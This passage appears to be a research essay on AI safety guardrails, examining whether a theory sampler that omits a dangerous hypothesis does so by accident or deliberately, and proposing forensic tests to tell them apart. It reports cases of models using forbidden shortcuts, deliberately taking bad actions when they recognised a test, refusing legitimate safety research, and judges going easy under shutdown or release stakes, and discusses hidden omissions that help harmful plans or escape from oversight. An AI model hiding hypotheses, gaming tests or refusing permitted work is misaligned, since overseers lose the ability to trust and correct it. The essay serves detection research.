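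The paper also gives a formal version, based on shuffling possible futures. A permitted shuffle leaves the past unchanged and exchanges futures that are equally probable under the prior, such as heads and tails for an untossed coin. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if its answer to a question never changes when the futures in the question are shuffled this way. A training process is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and its shuffled counterpart alike.

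In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step. The published prediction affects the move, and any predicted probability of "up" between 25 and 75 per cent is self-fulfilling. A Predictor could therefore steer the number while being perfectly accurate. But up and down are mirror images in this world, so if an invariant Predictor gives "up" 60 per cent when the number is at −3, it must give "up" 40 per cent at 3. It can't steer the number to 5 from both positions, because it would have to push the number up at both. It could still steer towards zero, which is its own mirror image.

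This protection is also limited to futures that the prior treats as interchangeable. Its strength depends on how many such symmetries people can express as questions, which the paper does not analyse. Bengio and colleagues concede that the requirement is hard to certify from a system's behaviour.

The proof that the exact posterior is consequence-invariant also works for a posterior from which somebody has deleted D, because the shuffles leave theories untouched. A Predictor that always misses D can therefore satisfy the formal definition perfectly, whether it misses D by accident or because someone wanted D gone. The finished Predictor's answers don't show which of these happened, which is a good reason to place the requirement on the training process.

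### The safety theorem

Bengio and colleagues propose a statistical sign of intention, which is reliably reaching an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. Reaching such an outcome once could be luck, but reaching it every time requires some signal of how close it is, which consequence-invariant training does not provide.

The harms they consider, such as an AI system escaping human oversight, would normally require many wrong safety judgements that fit together. In one of their examples, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users to cause them severe harm. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, since the theorem doesn't assume independence.

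The theorem calls a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering at all. It then sorts all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. This makes the comparison fair, because training favours a low loss and the Predictors in one band are about equally far from the posterior overall. Two numbers describe the danger:

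- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when engineers have only initialised the network at random.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases that fraction within a band.

After any amount of training, the dangerous fraction in each band is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability of a dangerous Predictor is a weighted average of these fractions, so

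P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

If R_shell were 10^(−12) and training could raise the dangerous fraction at most a thousandfold, the probability would be at most one in a billion. These values are invented, and according to the paper, nobody can compute either number directly. The proof is simple algebra, so the strength of the argument depends mainly on the reasons for expecting both numbers to be small.

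For R_shell, the reason is geometric. Predictors in a band can differ from the posterior in an enormous number of ways, and few of those ways support the same harmful plan. An appendix makes this more precise with a bound for each band:

dangerous fraction ≤ exp(K_train + K_init + ln N − d × Ψ)

Here d is roughly the number of independent ways Predictors in the band can differ, and Ψ measures how much rarer each of these differences makes dangerous Predictors. N is the number of harmful patterns. K_init allows for an initialisation that happens to favour dangerous Predictors, and K_train allows for training that does the same.

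Suppose Predictors can differ in a million directions, and 20 of these matter for some harm. If Predictors have equal room to vary in every direction, a random Predictor has on average 0.002 per cent of its squared deviation in those 20. By the paper's formula, the fraction of Predictors with at least 10 per cent in those 20 is below about 10^(−164,000).

For C_bad, the reason is consequence-invariance, which means that training gets no direct information about which Predictors are dangerous. Training could concentrate on them only if something it does respond to, such as gradient size, happened to correlate with danger.

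As the first section noted, the theorem leaves out honest, uncoordinated mistakes, which LawZero (2026) called "one-off" when it announced the paper. But honest mistakes can also be coordinated, so this exclusion doesn't cover every blind spot.

### One cause, twenty errors

Suppose a harmful plan has 20 steps, and the guardrail has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving each one. If the errors are independent, the chance that it approves all 20 is 0.05^20, or about 10^(−26), so an engineer who saw this happen would have strong reason to suspect intent.

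Now suppose that 5 per cent of training runs lose theory D, that only D predicts harm from any of the steps, and that the guardrail makes no other errors. The error rate for each step is still 5 per cent, but the probability of approving all 20 steps is also 5 per cent. One missing theory causes every error, so the errors are as coordinated as if someone had planned them.

The inference about intent depends just as much on which alternative we consider. Suppose one network in a million hides D strategically and approves all 20 steps. After we see the 20 approvals, intent is about 10^20 times as probable as independent errors, but 50,000 times less probable than a missing theory. Matching approvals are therefore strong evidence of intent only after we have ruled out a shared cause, such as a missing theory.

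D could be an obscure piece of chemistry, but it could also be the theory that an AI agent under supervision is concealing its plans. A guardrail that never sampled this theory might assign an innocent explanation to each step of an escape from human control, one of the harms the paper lists.

The theorem formally covers such a case, because the definition of a dangerous Predictor depends on its effects and doesn't mention intention. Bengio and colleagues answer a related objection by arguing that the harmful pattern must be rare whether it comes from a hidden optimiser, an ordinary approximation error or a posterior that explains the data through a hidden strategic actor. They take the same view of a systematic misreading of language that happened to serve a harmful plan.

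But a shared cause can leave the bound true but useless. If 5 per cent of the Predictors in some band lack D at the start, and lacking D makes them dangerous, then R_shell is at least 0.05. If the share lacking D is only 10^(−26) at the start but training raises it to 5 per cent of a band, then C_bad is at least 5 × 10^24. Either way, the theorem can't guarantee a probability below 5 per cent.

The appendix measures how much coordination a harm requires by counting only independent deviations, so 20 errors from one missing theory may count as a single deviation. According to the appendix, the geometric argument can also fail if harmful deviations lie along flat directions, where changes hardly affect the loss.

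Losing D is probably such a change. In the more realistic version of the running example, it lowers the estimated risk from 0.00999 to 0.001. This raises the loss, measured by forward KL, by 0.014 nats on each question that depends on D. If one training question in a thousand depends on D, the average loss rises by only 0.000014 nats.

Consistency checks would not help much either. Bengio and colleagues expect a dangerous Predictor to struggle to keep its answers coherent, since its false judgements must fit with everything else it says. This is reasonable for a system that lies about particular questions. But a posterior without D is still a proper probability distribution, so all its answers agree with one another.

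The case for a small C_bad is also weaker for blind spots than for deliberate deception. Training tends to lose theories that are long, hard to compute with or rarely written about. If theories of unusual accidents often have these features, training will favour dangerous Predictors even without any signal about which theories predict harm. In the paper's terms, this would be an accidental correlation, which K_train is meant to account for. The size of this correlation is an empirical question.

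The paper's requirement that training give substantial weight to questions about harm reduces the problem, because it increases the penalty for errors on them. In the example, raising the share of questions that depend on D from one in a thousand to one in ten would increase the penalty for losing D a hundredfold. The training method must still be able to detect the error, however. The theorem's framework assumes an objective that only the exact posterior minimises, but the trajectory balance loss can be zero on everything a sampler produces while D is missing, as the section on reverse KL showed.

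The paper's fallback argument requires no assumption about C_bad. But like the accuracy argument, it relies on convergence to the posterior, so a lasting omission of D would undermine both.

The theorem doesn't cover omissions that come from the data, because it measures danger by the posterior's own estimate of harm. If a filter has removed the observations that support D, the posterior may give D almost no weight. A Predictor that ignores D is then accurate by this standard and doesn't count as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues say their results don't settle whether the data contain enough information about the relevant hazards.

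### Preferences copied from human authors

Suppose a product may be harmful, and the manufacturer's scientists deliberately leave that hypothesis out of their papers to protect sales. A language model trained on those papers may omit the hypothesis too, but only because it rarely appeared in the training data. The model would omit it whatever the consequences, so its omission is a blind spot inherited from the scientists' deliberate one.

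The model could also learn the rule behind the scientists' omissions, which is to leave out a harmful side effect when mentioning it would hurt their employer. Given the same evidence, it would then omit D in a report for the manufacturer and include D in a report for a regulator. This omission depends on its expected effects, as the scientists' did, so it counts as deliberate under the criterion even if the model has no stake in the sales.

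Fornasiere and colleagues argue that people write with purposes, and that a predictor trained on their text learns how they pursue those purposes. Lu and Bengio suggest that imitating human drives could explain some misbehaviour that serves none of the user's goals, such as AI systems breaking safety rules to protect other AI systems.

Consequence-invariance alone wouldn't prevent deliberate omission, because a model trained on a fixed collection of text is never rewarded for the effects of its answers but can still copy a rule that takes effects into account. The Scientist AI design relies on contextualization to prevent this. If the training data attribute a claim to a company's scientist, the Predictor has to explain why the scientist made it, and protecting sales is one possible explanation. To avoid inheriting a rule that considers effects, the 2026 design also doesn't start the Predictor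 from a pretrained language model. A guardrail that uses a fine-tuned language model to propose theories, as in LawZero's short-term plan, could still contain such a rule.

### Omissions that benefit someone

An omission can be convenient without being deliberate, because any error in a risk estimate is likely to benefit someone. If the sampler misses D because D is long, a company that wants its actions approved may benefit, but that benefit did not cause the omission.

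The benefit of a missing hypothesis becomes a cause of the omission when people use it to choose between networks. Suppose a developer trains ten samplers, each with a 5 per cent chance of losing D by accident, and keeps the one whose guardrail blocks the fewest actions in use. There is a 40 per cent chance that at least one of the ten lacks D, and if one does, the developer will tend to pick it. Selection can therefore raise the risk that the chosen sampler lacks D from 5 to 40 per cent, even though consequences played no part in any of the training runs.

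Each sampler lost D through a blind spot, but the effects of that omission led the company to choose a sampler that lacks D. The developer may not know that D exists. The 2026 paper rules out this kind of selection by requiring developers to choose between saved versions using only measures computed from the fixed data. This part of consequence-invariance is easy to overlook because it concerns an organisation's habits as much as its training code.

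### Choices the objective leaves open

If several outputs satisfy the training objective equally well, something other than the objective must determine which one the sampler produces, and a hidden preference could do so without making the sampler do worse on the objective. Bengio and colleagues mostly rule this out in principle by choosing an objective that only the posterior minimises.

Sometimes two different predictions would each be accurate if published. Suppose that publishing a 90 per cent chance of a bank failure would start a run on the bank and make that figure correct, while publishing 5 per cent would keep customers calm and make that figure correct instead. The 2026 design leaves the choice between such predictions to ordinary program code with explicit criteria that people can audit. Fornasiere and colleagues also mention the option of picking the prediction that commits least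 about the future.

This problem mostly doesn't arise for theories about existing data, because announcing a theory doesn't change what people have already observed. A theory sampler's freedom comes mainly from its limited capacity. Suppose a fifth theory, E, also has a posterior probability of 0.01 but predicts no harm, and the network has room for only one of D and E. Dropping either adds the same 0.01 nats to the reverse KL. An honest network might drop D because of its random starting weights or the order in which it was trained on the two theories, but a network with a hidden preference for the action could drop D every time and have no higher loss than the honest one.

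## Tests that tell the two apart

An engineer who finds that a sampler almost never produces theory D can investigate the cause in at least six ways. Each compares the sampler's behaviour with what we would expect from a blind spot and from an omission that depended on the effects of leaving D out.

Most of the relevant evidence comes from language models. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses the term "model forensics" for finding out why a model did something suspicious, and lists ten cases that turned out to have innocent explanations. In one, Anthropic put fake defamatory content about itself into the search results of its model Claude Opus 4.5, and the model made up search results. Closer inspection of this apparent deception showed that the model had taken the content for an attack hidden in its input, which it had been trained to ignore.

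### Asking the estimator about the missing theory

The easiest test is to give D to the estimator and check whether it returns a probability of about 0.01. If it does, the estimator is accurate on D and the problem is in the generator.

A figure of 0.0005 would be harder to interpret. It could be a deliberate underestimate, but an incomplete search over D's hidden facts produced the same number in an earlier example. The engineer needs a harmless theory to compare with D, one that is as long and as hard to compute. If its probability also comes out 20 times too low, the difficulty of the computation is the likely cause. If only D's probability is too low, the cause has something to do with D's content.

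The wording of D can also affect the result. Bengio and colleagues recommend testing a Predictor with paraphrases, translations and pairs of statements that differ in one respect, such as "D is true" and "a chemist claimed D". If D gets 0.01 in English and 0.0005 in French, the estimator is probably processing the French incorrectly.

A fair score for D doesn't rule out that the generator left it out on purpose, because the generator could do that without changing the estimator's score. It also doesn't fully rule out strategic concealment by the estimator, which might still answer a direct question correctly because the question shows that somebody already knows about D.

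Networks can also recognise answers that they don't produce. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 factual questions to three language models with seven to nine billion parameters and drew 1,000 answers to each question. For 9 per cent of the questions, the correct answer never appeared, yet a classifier that read the model's internal activity ranked it above every wrong answer. The questions were about facts such as who wrote a book or made a product, which a model has no obvious reason to hide. A wide gap between what a network proposes and what it can recognise is therefore weak evidence of intent.

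### Predicting omissions from ordinary causes

One missing theory can't reveal a pattern, so the engineer can collect several hundred theories with known scores and record which ones the sampler omits. A logistic regression then estimates how much each possible cause contributes:

ln[P(omitted) / (1 − P(omitted))] = a + b₁ × length + b₂ × ln(corpus frequency) + b₃ × ln(computing cost) + b₄ × ln(visits in training) + b₅ × consequential

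The last variable is 1 if leaving out the theory would change a guardrail's decision, and 0 otherwise. Someone who doesn't know which theories are missing should assign it. If the omissions are blind spots and the regression includes what causes them, b₅ should be close to zero. If the network omits theories because of their effect on the decision, b₅ should be positive. A value of 1.1 would mean that the odds of omission are three times as high for consequential theories as for otherwise similar harmless ones.

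In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of analysis to 23 language models. They built 11 simulated settings in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of. In one, an assistant chose which messages a chief executive would see, and could hold back a message that recommended discontinuing the assistant.

AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* varied 12 features of these settings independently, over more than 600,000 runs. Six were strategic, such as a conflict between the model's goal and the humans' goals, and six were not, such as the date. The two groups explained about equal shares of the changes in behaviour, though that result depends partly on which features the researchers chose. A conflict of goals multiplied the odds of disapproved behaviour by roughly 1.5. AISI points out that a conflict could affect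 a model by giving it something to pursue, or just by drawing its attention to the opportunity. A positive b₅ would not distinguish between these explanations either.

The visit count can hide deliberate avoidance, because in on-policy training a sampler rarely visits the theories it rarely produces, whatever the reason. If a network steered away from D on purpose, the regression would attribute the omission to a lack of visits, and b₅ would show no sign of intent. Counting visits only in the first few batches, before the network has learned much, reduces this problem.

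The engineer must also leave D out of the analysis. The engineer noticed D because it is both missing and dangerous, so including it would bias the result towards a link between the two. Järviniemi and colleagues call this kind of error circular analysis. Their early tests typically produced no disapproved behaviour, so they had to change the settings until some appeared. To limit the bias, they judged each change on randomly chosen combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

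### One hundred matched pairs

Matching is a simpler alternative to regression. Suppose the engineer assembles 100 pairs of theories. The two theories in each pair have the same length, corpus frequency, compute requirements and posterior probability, but only one is consequential. The sampler omits 25 of the consequential theories and 10 of the others.

The usual test for comparing two percentages treats these as two separate groups of 100. The overall omission rate is 35 out of 200, or 17.5 per cent, so

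z = (0.25 − 0.10) / √(0.175 × 0.825 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 2.8

If consequences made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would arise about once in 190 experiments. But this test assumes that the two groups are independent, and the engineer deliberately matched them in pairs. When both theories in a pair are long and obscure, the sampler will tend to miss both.

McNemar's test is designed for matched pairs. It ignores the pairs in which the sampler omits both theories or neither, because they don't show which kind it omits more readily. Write b for the number of pairs in which only the consequential theory is missing, and c for the number in which only the harmless one is. Then

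z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

The totals of 10 and 25 don't determine the result, because they don't show how many pairs lost both theories.

| Pairs missing both | Only the consequential one missing | Only the harmless one missing | z | Exact two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 3.0 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 15 | 0 | 3.9 | 0.00006 |

The same totals can therefore give moderate or very strong evidence of a link, so an engineer who reports only the totals leaves out the information needed to tell which.

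McNemar's test still assumes that the pairs are independent. In the middle row, 25 pairs are missing exactly one theory. If these pairs came from only five topics, the sampler might have lost a whole topic at a time, and the engineer would have five observations instead of 25. Even if the missing theory was more often the consequential one in all five topics, the two-sided p-value would still be 0.06.

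### Filters and refusals that look like intent

A significant result shows that omission is correlated with consequences, but data filtering alone can produce this correlation. Suppose the sampler normally omits 10 per cent of theories like these, and developers have removed dangerous text from the training data, which affects 30 of the 100 consequential theories and none of the harmless ones. If the sampler omits 60 per cent of the affected theories, we would expect 18 omissions among those 30 and seven among the other 70, for a total of 25, the same number as in the example.

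Filtering also defeats the matching, because the engineer may have matched the pairs on how often each theory appears in public text, while the network learned from the filtered text. Matching on the filtered text would help, but only someone with access to the training set could do it.

Refusal training can have the same effect, because a model trained to decline dangerous requests may also decline harmless or useful ones. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that AISI found Claude 4.5 models more likely to refuse some safety research, including work on reducing self-preservation in AI systems. A model that protected its own interests might also refuse such work. Anthropic investigated similar cases in a later model and found that the model may have mistaken the requests for attempts to get around its safety training.

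Under the counterfactual criterion, an omission caused by filtered data is a blind spot. A refusal habit is harder to classify, because developers rewarded refusals to reduce misuse. But a network can learn this habit without trying to get an action past a guardrail.

A third group of theories would help separate these explanations from intent. The engineer could add 100 theories that sound just as dangerous but can't affect any decision, such as theories about accidents in a factory that has closed. If a filter or a refusal habit is responsible, the sampler should omit about 25 of these too. If the sampler omits theories because of their effects on decisions, and has learned which decisions are still open, it should omit only about 10.

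### Changing the stakes

The most direct test of intent is to change the stakes with the mechanical lock described earlier. D should reappear only if the network was omitting it to get the action approved.

Järviniemi and colleagues varied a similar strategic feature, whether the disapproved action would achieve its purpose. It was not among the four features with the largest effects. Two of those four were strategic (whether the model had a stated goal, and whether that goal conflicted with the humans' goals), and the other two were plain instructions about how to behave.

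Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, varied what they told language models about the consequences of their scores when judging whether other models' answers were safe. Three judges each assessed the same 1,520 answers under four prompts. One prompt mentioned no consequences. The other three each added a sentence saying that low scores would cause the judged model to be retrained, that low scores would cause it to be permanently shut down, or that high scores would cause it to be released to millions of users.

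The judges mostly became more lenient. The largest shift came under the prompt about release to millions of users, which the researchers had expected to make the judges stricter. Under that prompt, one judge flagged 23.3 per cent of a set of borderline answers as unsafe, down from 33.1 per cent. The researchers suggest that the judges had learned to avoid conflict and were not reasoning about the consequences. So the stakes can change a model's output even when the change makes little sense as a strategy.

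The prompt without consequences was also one sentence shorter than the others, so adding text of any kind may have caused part of the shift. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose pronouns and found that uninformative context caused large, systematic shifts. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), gibberish reduced GPT-5.2's preference for helping poor people by 5.4 per cent and false arithmetic reduced it by about 11 per cent, but neither affected DeepSeek V3.2.

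A test on a sampler should therefore include a placebo, such as a sentence about a lock on an unrelated machine. Only the difference between the sampler's results with the real lock and with the placebo would count as an effect of the stakes.

Stakes can also change the correct answer. Some professional rules depend on severity. For example, a doctor may break confidentiality to prevent serious harm but not minor harm. *ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) tested 12 models on dilemmas in medicine, law, finance and national security, using low-stakes and high-stakes versions of each case that had the same correct answer under the rule. The share of appropriate answers still differed between versions by an average of 10.3 percentage points, and the gap varied greatly between models. The corresponding precaution for a sampler is to check that the new stakes leave D's posterior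 probability at 0.01.

An apparent effect can also be due to chance. A perfect sampler leaves D out of 37 per cent of batches of 100 draws. If an engineer notices such a batch, adds the lock and draws another 100, D will appear in the new batch 63 per cent of the time even if the lock does nothing. The engineer therefore needs to compare fresh draws made with the lock to fresh draws made without it.

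The hardest problem is that a network may recognise the test. Gerson and Aditya, in *how to design environments for understanding model motives*, warn that test environments can be contrived in many ways, and a contrived test is easier to recognise. Recognition can also cause false alarms. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Gemini models sometimes realised that a test was designed to detect a particular bad action and deliberately took it.

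### Retraining with other seeds, objectives and data

Engineers can also retrain the sampler, changing one ingredient at a time. If D is missing because of an unlucky starting point, a new random seed should usually bring it back, though perhaps the sampler will then miss some other theory. If reverse KL is the cause, forward KL should restore D, as it restored the lost mode in the lattice experiments of Nicoli and colleagues. If a filter is the cause, training on unfiltered text should restore D. If the omission is deliberate, it should persist as long as the training contains whatever gave the network its goal, and the theories missing from different runs should have similar effects rather than similar lengths or topics.

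Engineers need a fixed cut-off for the coverage ratio to compare runs. Nicoli and colleagues, for example, count a mode as dropped when the ratio falls below a small fraction.

Retraining with new seeds can quickly rule out bad luck. If one run in 20 loses D by accident, the chance that three new runs all lose it by accident is about 1 in 8,000. But an omission that appears with every seed may come from anything the runs share, including the filter, the objective, the network's design or a goal.

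Bengio and colleagues suggest a similar procedure for testing their safety theorem. Engineers would train many Predictors from independent starting points, sort them by training loss, and search for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but finding none would prove little, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. Even if a search that reliably detects deliberate omissions found none in 300 runs, engineers could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about one run in 100 produces one.

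Retraining also shows what a training recipe tends to produce, which may differ from what happened in the network being studied. A rare accident in the original run might never recur.

### Raising exploration or computing power

If training never reached D, more exploration should reach it at a predictable rate. In the earlier example, reaching D took ten choices, each of which the network made only one time in ten. The same calculation gives the expected rate for any share of random choices.

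| Share of random choices | D should appear about once in |
|---|---|
| None | 10 billion draws |
| 10% | 470 million draws |
| 20% | 53 million draws |
| 30% | 10 million draws |

The two explanations predict different results after training has scored D many times. If the omission was a blind spot, the network's own probability of producing D, without random choices, should rise towards 0.01. If something in the training still rewards the omission, that probability should stay low or fall back. The visits themselves don't separate the two explanations, because an outside program makes the random choices and will build D at the same rates whatever the network's tendencies are.

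A failure to recover can also be unintentional. The network may lack the capacity for D, or the updates may be too small to see. Drawing more samples without further training can also soon stop helping. For one type of question in the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, the last 200 of 1,000 answers added only 0.003 to the total probability of the answers found, so another thousand draws would probably have added little.

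Gupta and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models deliberately underperformed on tests of ability. Such a model might improve erratically, or not at all, as engineers gave it more computing power. But a real motive can also produce steady change. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a coding task in which the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to fix many existing errors before it could save its work. It used a forbidden shortcut in 13 per cent of runs. The rate fell smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors, as they had predicted it would if the model was avoiding effort.

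Which variable the engineer changes therefore matters more than whether the curve is smooth. If the sampler steadily recovers missing hypotheses as exploration increases, that points to a failed search, whereas omissions that change steadily with the benefit of omitting D point to a motive.

### Looking for the theory inside the network

The last test is to check whether the network represents D internally while leaving it out. Engineers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to recognise when the network is processing a particular theory. If training never reached D and the network learned nothing about D from text, the probe should find no representation of D. A network that omits D because of what D predicts must normally have some representation of D, or at least of the danger it describes.

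But *Inside-Out* shows that a network can represent an answer and never produce it, even with no apparent reason to hide it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) found a similar separation in conversation. All six language models studied represented what the sender of a message was trying to achieve, but three didn't act on it by default. For example, someone who shared a first creative project might get a list of improvements.

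Comparing the probe's results on consequential and harmless omitted theories would be more informative than a single result. If the probe finds 60 per cent of each group, whether the network represents an omitted theory doesn't depend on the theory's consequences. If it finds 60 per cent of the consequential theories and 10 per cent of the harmless ones, the network handles the two groups differently, though a refusal habit could also cause this.

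Finding no trace of D is useful only if the probe reliably detects similar theories that the network does produce. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network might hold beliefs it can't express as statements, and a probe trained on stated theories could miss these too.

### How often the tests are wrong

The studies above report how much behaviour changed, but none measured how often such tests misjudge the cause of an omission. Measuring this would require cases where researchers are certain of the cause. *Model Incrimination*, which investigated suspicious behaviour in six simulated environments, had no such cases and relied on agreement between independent experiments. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why such certainty is hard to get. If a text-only model asserts something and later contradicts it, it isn't obvious which statement reflects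 its belief. Researchers also still dispute what goals language models have, if any.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes building two models that do the same bad thing, one on purpose and one by mistake, and checking whether an investigation incriminates only the first. Theory samplers would suit this experiment well. Engineers could choose theories small enough to score exactly, let some samplers lose D through poor exploration, and reward others for getting an action approved. Investigators who didn't know which was which would then apply all six tests. If they accused none of 50 samplers that had lost D through poor exploration, the true rate of false accusations would probably be below 6 per cent.

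None of the studies described here used any of the six tests to find out why a theory sampler omitted a theory. The closest are the lattice experiments, which changed the objective, and the exploration experiments on grids and molecules. These experiments measured coverage but did not consider intent or use theories scored against data. The evidence in this section for four of the tests comes entirely from language models: scoring a supplied theory, testing for a link with consequences, changing the stakes, and reading internal activity.

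### Reading the results together

No single test settles the cause, but some combinations leave few explanations standing.

| Combined results | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|
| The estimator scores D fairly, exploration restores D, and the stakes make no difference | Training never reached D |
| D and equally long harmless theories all get scores that are too low, and more computing power corrects them | Computing cost |
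| Dangerous-sounding theories are missing even when no decision depends on them, and unfiltered text restores them | Data filter |
| The same theories are missing, but they return only when engineers remove refusal training | Refusal habit |
| Omissions follow the stakes but not the placebo, across many topics, after training has scored the theories often | The network omits theories for their effects |

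The last row would justify treating the omission as deliberate and distrusting the network's other answers. It would not show how the network came to behave this way, or whether it pursues a general goal or follows a narrow rule copied from human authors. Evidence this specific is possible in principle. *Model Incrimination* tested predictions in this way and concluded that cheating on tasks to get a higher score is strategic in leading models but not in weaker ones.

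Many investigations will end without a clear pattern. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collected real incidents involving AI systems, had its classifier label uncertain cases as ordinary errors. This rule reduces false accusations but misses more real cases, which is sensible when counting incidents in public reports. For a guardrail, engineers could record the cause as unknown and repair the omission anyway.

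A test that finds no intent is only weak evidence against it, because the test may have missed it. In one study, researchers let Kimi K2 Thinking choose how widely a reviewer would look at its work. A model that knew it had done wrong should have chosen a narrow review more often after taking the shortcut, but Kimi never did. The researchers note that the model might have recognised the test, found it confusing, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to cover it up.

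Finding an ordinary cause is stronger evidence of a blind spot than finding no sign of intent, because engineers can remove the cause and see D return. Suppose, with invented figures, that one omission in ten is deliberate, and that a search for intent detects 60 per cent of deliberate omissions and wrongly flags 5 per cent of blind spots. If the search finds nothing, the probability of intent falls from 10 to about 4.5 per cent. Suppose also that restoring the filtered text would bring D back in half of all blind spots but in only 1 per cent of deliberate omissions. If D returns, the probability of intent falls from 10 to about 0.2 per cent.

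If D recovers to its full probability of 0.01, the filter accounts for the whole omission. If it recovers only to 0.003, something else is still suppressing it, and the engineer has to keep investigating.
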